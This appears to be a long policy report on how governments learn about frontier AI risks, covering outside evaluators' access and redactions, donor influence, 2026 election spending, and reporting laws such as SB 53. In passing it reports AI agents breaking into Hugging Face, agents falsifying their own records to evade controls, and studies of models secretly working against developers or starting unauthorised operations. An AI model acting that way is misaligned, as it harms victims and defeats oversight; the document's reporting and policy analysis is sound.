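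METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI. That is 4% of what Congress gives the American testing centre for a year, so an evaluator that refused free credits could afford far fewer investigations.

Companies also want a say over the text, and the terms have varied:

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
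|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol test, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve it |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Transcripts, agents' messages, interviews with researchers | Redact anything non-public except the outline of scope and terms |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Training and computing data, results of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
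| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Redact narrow, predefined categories, and METR may criticise the redactions |

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the Sol test. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had worked under a similar arrangement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

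In the Hugging Face case, the investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them print 30 word for word. They paraphrased some others, which kept the substance but left readers less able to judge whether the investigators had interpreted the agents correctly.

### What happened to the embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that the two companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

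Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team's six members got company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

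METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially, but it pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

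METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what deep access can produce, although it began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

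METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider without access to that data could not have discovered this.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.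 This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress could add to the risks METR studies, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. For now, officials have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under these agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI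 refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. He has a point, because OpenAI gives each group the resources it needs for an agreed project, whereas an employee can investigate something unexpected in another part of the company. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may expand them.

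### Can companies still say no?

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep giving METR access. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

An evaluator who knows this may hold back. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank in writing that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much milder this made the report.

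However, companies that refuse access now face public criticism. OpenAI could have stopped after the first two days, but the investigators would then have published a report listing what was missing. It gave them more data instead. Senator Hawley still objected in his letter to the restrictions that remained.

Anthropic was willing to accept some of that downside in November, when it redacted most of METR's best evidence two weeks before its stock market listing. The listing still valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation is weak evidence of how much the secrecy mattered to investors, because many of them probably welcomed the news that Anthropic was progressing so quickly.

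For a refusal to hurt a developer, someone also has to notice it. As in Milgrom and Roberts' model, silence is informative only if people know there is something to disclose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. A developer that stayed out avoided any such finding and got little bad publicity for it.

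Evaluators can gain some leverage by publishing what they asked for and did not get. An official with an hour to read one of their reports should probably spend the first ten minutes on the scope and the redactions. An official who did this with the Hugging Face report would learn that the investigators had not assessed OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

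## Do the donors bias the advice governments get?

Companies control what outside evaluators can see, and donors decide which evaluators and think tanks have the money to operate. Donors can bias advice by pressing grantees to change their findings, or by funding people who already agree with them. Funding like-minded people involves no misconduct, but officials may hear far more of one view than its merits justify. Critics have mostly found evidence of like-minded funding, though they often write as if they had found donors pressing grantees.

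### Do a few foundations place their own people in government?

Politico made the best-documented case in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which write much of Congress's AI legislation, or at RAND and CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded. That December, Politico reported on RAND's part in Biden's executive order.

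An official could get the same view from a fellow, a think tank's report and an outside expert without knowing that one foundation had paid for all three. Suppose three advisers each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If the advisers reason independently and all agree, there is a 93% chance that they are right. If they all took their answer from the same seminar, the chance is still 70%.

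The grants and placements were real, but Politico did not show that any fellow or researcher had changed their advice because Open Philanthropy wanted it. The host offices direct the fellows' work. Grantees also disagree about important questions. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch, which Coefficient funds, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their move dismayed many people who worry about AI safety.

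That disagreement is only partly reassuring, because people who differ over whether to speed up or slow down AI may all assume that it will soon transform the economy. An official who wants to test that assumption should also ask experts who doubt it, and a funder that selects for concern about powerful AI is unlikely to supply many of them.

### How did the criticism become a charge of conspiracy?

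Many of the field's early donors and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford around 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused what he called the "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country, according to Fortune (2025).

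The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon said on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development and named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

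Pentagon officials, whose department was still in dispute with Anthropic, joined the campaign. Emil Michael, an under secretary, called effective altruism "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into law. The campaign does not seem to have worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

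Conservative outlets looked for links between the people raising the alarm. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the charge in the Washington Examiner. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went furthest and alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its evidence consists mostly of shared funders, past jobs, friendships, accounts on an effective altruism forum, and the order in which events happened. Some of the claims are accurate and others are not:

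| Claim | What a check shows |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round (Townhall) | Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz took part |
| Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute (The Stanford Review) | He is a co-founder, but Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run it |
| Anthropic gave money to Representatives Lieu and Obernolte (The Stanford Review) | Companies cannot legally give to federal candidates, so it must have come from employees or a political action committee |
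| Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR (The Stanford Review) | True |
| METR's report prepared the ground for calls to slow down (The Stanford Review) | OpenAI itself had asked for the investigation |

The Stanford Review does have evidence of coordination. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown. The letter openly acknowledged their support.

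Somebody also planned the publicity for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, says that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. People with a big announcement often prepare this way, and it doesn't show that donors arranged the resignation. Townhall adds that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared the post were foreign, which is unremarkable because most of X's users live outside the United States.

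Guilt by association can be used against almost anyone. Sacks and Joe Lonsdale both edited The Stanford Review as students. Lonsdale later backed Leading the Future, the main election group opposing strict AI rules, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. None of this shows that either man had anything to do with the article.

The personal ties matter more for METR, because Amodei proposed it as a judge of his own company. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) correctly reports that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) relays the New York Post's argument that such ties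 create a conflict of interest, which METR denies. METR later found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration. This is some evidence for METR's position, but one unwelcome finding can't rule out that friendship might keep others out of its reports.

Critics have also inflated the sums involved. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* counts $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient, but that covers every cause the funder supports, including malaria prevention. The New York Post used the report to show what AI "doomers" had spent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive. Bull Moose Project also says Moskovitz has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. That figure is more relevant, because a Republican official might reasonably take it into account when weighing advice from groups Moskovitz funds, even though charity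 grants cannot pay for campaigns.

In his newsletter, TheZvi, Mowshowitz argues against the theory that companies spread fear to win favourable rules. If they wanted to do that, he says, they would not discourage their own staff from talking about the danger, and worried employees would not have to resign to speak. This is good evidence against a single plan to spread fear, but a company could still welcome some warnings, such as those that support the rules it wants, and discourage others.

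### What happened when people looked for coordination elsewhere?

OpenAI had already suspected that its critics were working together. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. OpenAI sought his private communications about SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which Encode had supported.

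OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it. Encode and the Midas Project, which also received a subpoena, said that Musk did not fund them. OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk's funding in a lawsuit he had brought, but messages about a state bill have little to do with who paid for a court brief. Answering such subpoenas can also take up much of a small nonprofit's time and money.

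There are also signs of coordination among people who oppose AI rules. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Matching posts are stronger evidence of coordination than a shared employer ten years ago, because people rarely choose the same words independently. But they don't show who supplied the wording or whether anyone paid for it. Johnston founded the Midas Project, so he has a side in this dispute.

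### Do the donors profit from the advice?

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Macroscopic Ventures, three of the field's largest funders, all invested early in Anthropic. Townhall exaggerates their share when it concludes that "the people who own Anthropic" also fund the movement to regulate it. Google owns 13.4% of the company and Amazon 14.6%, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). But even a small stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion can be worth a fortune.

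How donors hold shares in AI companies affects their motives. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. A donor who does this can no longer spend the gains on himself, but his charities will have more to give if Anthropic does well. American rules generally require investors to disclose a stake in a listed company only once it exceeds 5%, so early investors with small stakes, such as Tallinn, can usually keep, sell or give away their shares without telling the public.

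Anthropic's founders have a much larger interest. Before the listing, each held about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A founder who gave away the promised 80% would keep about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost that founder $400 million and charity $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces the private motive to protect the share price but adds a charitable one. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the listing.

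These interests could push advice towards stricter or looser rules. Compulsory audits could help Anthropic because large companies can spread the cost over more customers. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a start-up with $50 million in sales, but 0.02% at a company with $50 billion. An investor who cared only about profit might therefore fund groups that want audits. The same investor would oppose a pause in training, strict liability for damage, or limits on sales, because each could cost Anthropic a great deal.

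The audit argument is weaker when a law exempts small companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would avoid most of the cost. Townhall argues that an approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic, but such a process would also exempt firms that train only small models and would mainly burden a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

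The donors' history is also hard to explain by a profit motive. Open Philanthropy was funding work on risks from advanced AI by 2015, six years before Anthropic's first large investment round. Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have interrupted Anthropic's work. He probably knew a pause was unlikely, so he risked little by signing. But he has also spent years funding groups whose success could sharply reduce the value of his investment.

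Nonprofits may be more vulnerable to bias than their donors. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that charities are already preparing for gifts from Anthropic's employees. A think tank that hopes for such a gift has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic now, and donation records wouldn't show this because no gift has been made yet. METR avoids this temptation by refusing money from employees of frontier AI companies, but few nonprofits can afford to do the same.

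Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to TNW. Coefficient gets most of its money from Facebook shares, which supports his claim. As more of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares, other funders will find it harder to claim the same distance from the company.

### Which risks do the donors leave out?

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions have long complained that warnings about future catastrophe take attention from people AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on language models, objected that the 2023 letter calling for a pause focused on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

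The donors' choices partly support this complaint. Coefficient limited its call for AI governance proposals to catastrophic risks. In 2025, the main AI safety funders gave more than five times what Humanity AI's foundations plan to spend each year on jobs, democracy and similar subjects.

But the safety donors have not necessarily taken money from other subjects. If Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety, he might well spend more on malaria or animal welfare rather than on discrimination in hiring. The charge of crowding out is stronger for things donors cannot easily increase, such as hearing time in Congress or the attention of a minister with one technology adviser.

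Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes the public less worried about AI's present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. These readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result, published in 2025, is evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe simply distract the public. However, the experiments measured opinions, and a committee that schedules a hearing on one danger has less time for the other.

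Supporters of faster AI development make the opposite complaint. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, told the New York Post that the donors promote "doomerism" without regard for the risk that America will fall behind. Officials do need estimates of what patients, scientists or businesses would lose under a rule, and a group founded to reduce catastrophic risk has less reason to produce them.

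Some of the same donors also fund work on benefits, though. Coefficient announced a fund of at least $120 million in 2025 to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, and the OpenAI Foundation hired a member of Coefficient's staff to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. AI companies also have strong reasons to tell officials about the benefits, so governments are less likely to overlook them. But the companies' estimates of benefits are likely to be optimistic, just as safety groups' estimates of risks may be pessimistic.

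### Should rich people have this much influence at all?

Even a well-meaning donor with no shares in AI companies exercises power that nobody voted to give them. Rob Reich, who has advised the American testing centre, set out this criticism of philanthropy in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that makes bad products loses customers and a politician who makes bad decisions can lose an election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees rarely criticise it because they want their grants renewed, and its founder can set its purposes for generations.

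Taxpayers also bear much of the cost. Suppose an American founder owns $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. Selling them would leave her about $762,000 after a federal tax of 23.8% on the gain. If she gives them to a charity instead, she avoids that tax and can deduct the gift from her other income, which at a 35% rate saves her up to $350,000. She is only about $412,000 worse off than if she had sold the shares and kept the money. The public gives up the other $588,000 in tax, but she alone decides which charity gets the million.

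Reich still defends foundations as a way of discovering good policies. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want profits, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that may fail or take 20 years. The public can then use the results to decide whether the government should take the idea over. Foundations can also make a society more pluralistic by funding causes that most voters do not care about.

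Testing AI models for dangerous abilities fits this defence well. METR's predecessor was doing this with philanthropic money by early 2023, before Britain or the United States had a government testing institute. Governments later adopted the idea and were free to change it. Berger makes a similar case in his Semafor interview. He calls safeguards "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly, and says AI companies should not regulate themselves.

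The defence is weaker when a donor pays for both an experiment and a campaign to make its result law. It is also weaker if the government never takes over, because the donor then provides a public service permanently. That could happen with AI evaluation, since Congress gives the government's own testing centre so little money. Officials may come to rely on METR because it is the best group available, even though nobody decided that Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project should help pay for America's AI inspectors.

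In practical terms, Reich's test is whether an elected government can examine the work, reject it and get a second opinion. A government can do this with a published legal study, but mostly cannot with an assessment based on data that only one donor-funded evaluator has seen. In that case, the company's secrecy is as much to blame as the donor's wealth.

### How does companies' own spending compare?

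AI companies spend less on formal lobbying than many people might guess. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million that year, twice what GovAI spent in 2025, but this included lobbying on other issues, from privacy to taxes. These figures leave out most of what gives companies influence, including staff who know about unreleased models and chief executives whom presidents want to meet.

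Companies also fund researchers and nonprofits. In 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a group of 15 research institutions. Anthropic has committed $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to TNW. Much of this will pay for useful work unrelated to regulation, but researchers who need a company's computing for their next project have a reason to be careful about criticizing it.

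The best-known dispute over such pressure involves Google and the New America think tank, which had received more than $21 million from Google, its then chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In 2017 Barry Lynn, an antitrust researcher at New America, praised a European fine on Google. New America soon parted with Lynn and his team. Lynn said this was because Google was displeased. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said that he had been uncooperative and that Google had not asked for his removal. Schmidt is now also a large AI safety donor, so any protection New America needed against him as a corporate funder would be just as useful to an AI nonprofit.

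There is no comparable public case of a safety foundation getting a researcher dismissed for an unwelcome finding. This may mean that foundations behave better, or that they choose grantees who rarely produce such findings. It would help to know whether groups that publicly disagreed with a major donor lost funding more often than similar groups that agreed.

### Who spent money on the 2026 elections, and who won?

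Campaign money follows different rules from charity grants, and some donors on each side of the debate over AI regulation give both. The largest AI election group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one federal law that would override state rules. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic had given at least $40 million by October to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

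| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million, to the nonprofit) |
| Spending reported after the vote | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

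The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, written just after the November vote, and Public First supplied its own total. Official records of independent election spending give lower figures. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million on the industry side by 6 November and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 races. Groups' own totals can also include costs that do not appear as independent election spending, such as transfers to other groups. Further official reports were due on 3 December.

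Gage takes her numbers from a tracker run by Transformer, which belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Critics could object to the source because Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund Tarbell, but they can check the tracker against the government filings it uses.

Smaller groups also supported stricter rules. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. That total overlaps with Public First's, so the two cannot be added together. It includes gifts from researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, which had just helped investigate OpenAI. Charity employees are allowed to give their own money to candidates, but readers of an investigation might reasonably want to know about such gifts.

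Anthropic's $40 million does not all count as campaign spending either. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not pay for elections. Such a condition may change little in practice. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on campaigns and half on advertisements about legislation. If a company gives it $10 million for legislation only, the group can move the other donors' $10 million to campaigns and double its election spending without breaking the condition.

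Spending more did not reliably win elections. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost 39% to 35%, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

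In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, which explains much of its high success rate. By Gage's count, it lost all three competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where related groups spent up to $4.8 million. Public First's Democrats generally won and its Republicans mostly lost. All ten candidates opposed by two populist groups lost, but most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

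Election groups can influence Congress without changing who wins. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Axios he donated to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared that a rich opponent would frighten politicians into silence. Such a threat would mainly keep politicians from giving speeches and introducing bills, which election results don't show. Industry groups also have the easier task, since blocking a federal law takes only 41 senators, while passing one usually takes 60.

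Leading the Future had become less of a threat by the autumn. It reported no new donations between July and September, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. He wrote to staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction", according to Common Dreams.

The specialised groups account for only part of the technology industry's political giving. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The Trump administration accuses safety donors of buying influence, but AI executives have given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

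### What would a group have to disclose?

Readers can often find out who gave to a super PAC, but much less about the groups around it. Build American AI can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors, and the side that wants stricter rules has its own transparency problem, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). A reader who wanted to judge the independence of a think tank or evaluator would need to know:

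- every donor who supplies more than about 5% of its budget, with the share, including people who give through donor-advised funds
- which major donors, directors and senior staff own shares in AI companies, or have close relatives who do or who work there
- free computing, model access and other help from companies, with its approximate value
- whether a donor or company chose the question, read drafts or could stop publication
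- money passing to or from related campaign groups, and any staff they share
- which government documents the group helped to draft, and what it proposed

The 5% threshold is a compromise. A group would struggle to replace a gift that large quickly, while naming everyone who gives $50 would expose ordinary supporters to harassment and give readers little useful information. Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the group could still publish the size of their gifts and whether they have a financial interest in AI.

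Open Philanthropy's public account of its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how such a statement might read. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and lived with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. Nine years later, critics presented some of these relationships as if they had not been disclosed before.

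## What would make governments less dependent on companies?

Knowing who funds a nonprofit helps an official weigh its advice, but it doesn't give the government access to AI companies' records. Governments can obtain those records through laws, agreements with the companies, or employees who come forward, and they can hire more experts of their own to interpret them. We can judge each measure by what information it yields, who can verify that information, what the measure costs and how it might fail.

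### What must companies report by law?

California passed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a model, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The EU's AI Act has many similar requirements.

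| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Duties before release | A published safety framework, and a transparency report no later than release | Mostly as in California | Notice within two weeks that a model has passed or will pass a computing threshold |
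| Internal use | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments, usually every three months | Mostly as in California | Mostly exempt |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

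California's summaries on internal use fill one of the largest gaps in what governments know. But companies write both the assessments and the summaries, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test the models. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own tests since August, but a company that keeps a model for its own research has few duties under the AI Act.

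The idea behind SB 53 came from Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended that California "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies are supposed to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The law has done more for the companies' part than for the government's, because checking requires staff who understand the evidence.

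Such people are scarce, as the later careers of the report's contributors show. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Two now work at Coefficient Giving. Cuéllar, one of the three experts who led California's 2025 report, has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. None of this is improper, but California now has to check companies that employ people who helped shape its approach.

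### Did the laws work when agents escaped?

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

The law's definition of an incident explains why. Most of its categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so agents that falsified their own records would not necessarily qualify. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho's newspaper that California should have kept his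 stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California can't quickly correct the definition either. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but in the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A broader definition of a reportable incident would give officials the near misses that are most useful for forecasting. It would also bring in more reports, and a state office with a handful of specialists might miss the serious ones. Companies could send a brief notice of every near miss and a full report only when officials request it.

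Shorter deadlines for reporting incidents would help too. After learning that someone had accessed the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI took between 10 and about 40 days to tell the government. A rule like New York's would have required it to report within three days if the access counted as an incident.

Regulators have shown little sign of enforcement so far. After the break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, but he announced no case under SB 53. New York's duties have not started. By early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, and its investigations of technology companies have usually taken years.

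The size of the fines also matters. In the earlier example, a company saved $20 million by slanting a report. It would still gain money even if it were certain to pay California's largest fine for one violation. In Europe, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, so with a 1.4% chance of the full fine, it would lose money on average by slanting the report.

Outside audits could help states find false reports. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. In California, Newsom recently signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors with independence standards. On 18 November 2026 he also published recommendations from an expert group that included Rob Reich. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group wants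 compulsory independent testing at every stage of training and use, wider incident reports, and power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down. The group also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. These proposals would give California much better information than SB 53 does, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

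### Do reporting laws hurt small developers or expose trade secrets?

Current laws place a modest burden on small developers. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those below its revenue limit are exempt from its heaviest duties. AI21 Labs' 2024 model would have needed more than 150 times as much computation to pass the computing threshold.

The boundary isn't always clear, though. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the count includes computation used to adjust a model later. A start-up that adapts a very large downloadable model may therefore have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is a frontier developer. Complying with three states' laws, each with its own deadlines, also costs more than complying with one federal law would. If California adopted compulsory testing at every stage of training, the exemption for small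 companies would matter more, because such testing would be far more expensive than reporting.

Companies worry more about their secrets. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and it exempts the confidential reports they send to the state from public-records requests. These rules protect the secrets from rivals who read the published documents, but not from hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns of the same danger in federal testing, because government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

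Governments can reduce this risk by collecting less information. A tester can often examine a model on the developer's computers and take away only the results. An official who needs to know how much AI speeds up a company's research could likewise inspect a sample of its records on site, without copying its training methods. This takes more staff time than asking for a file, and it works only if the company can't choose the sample.

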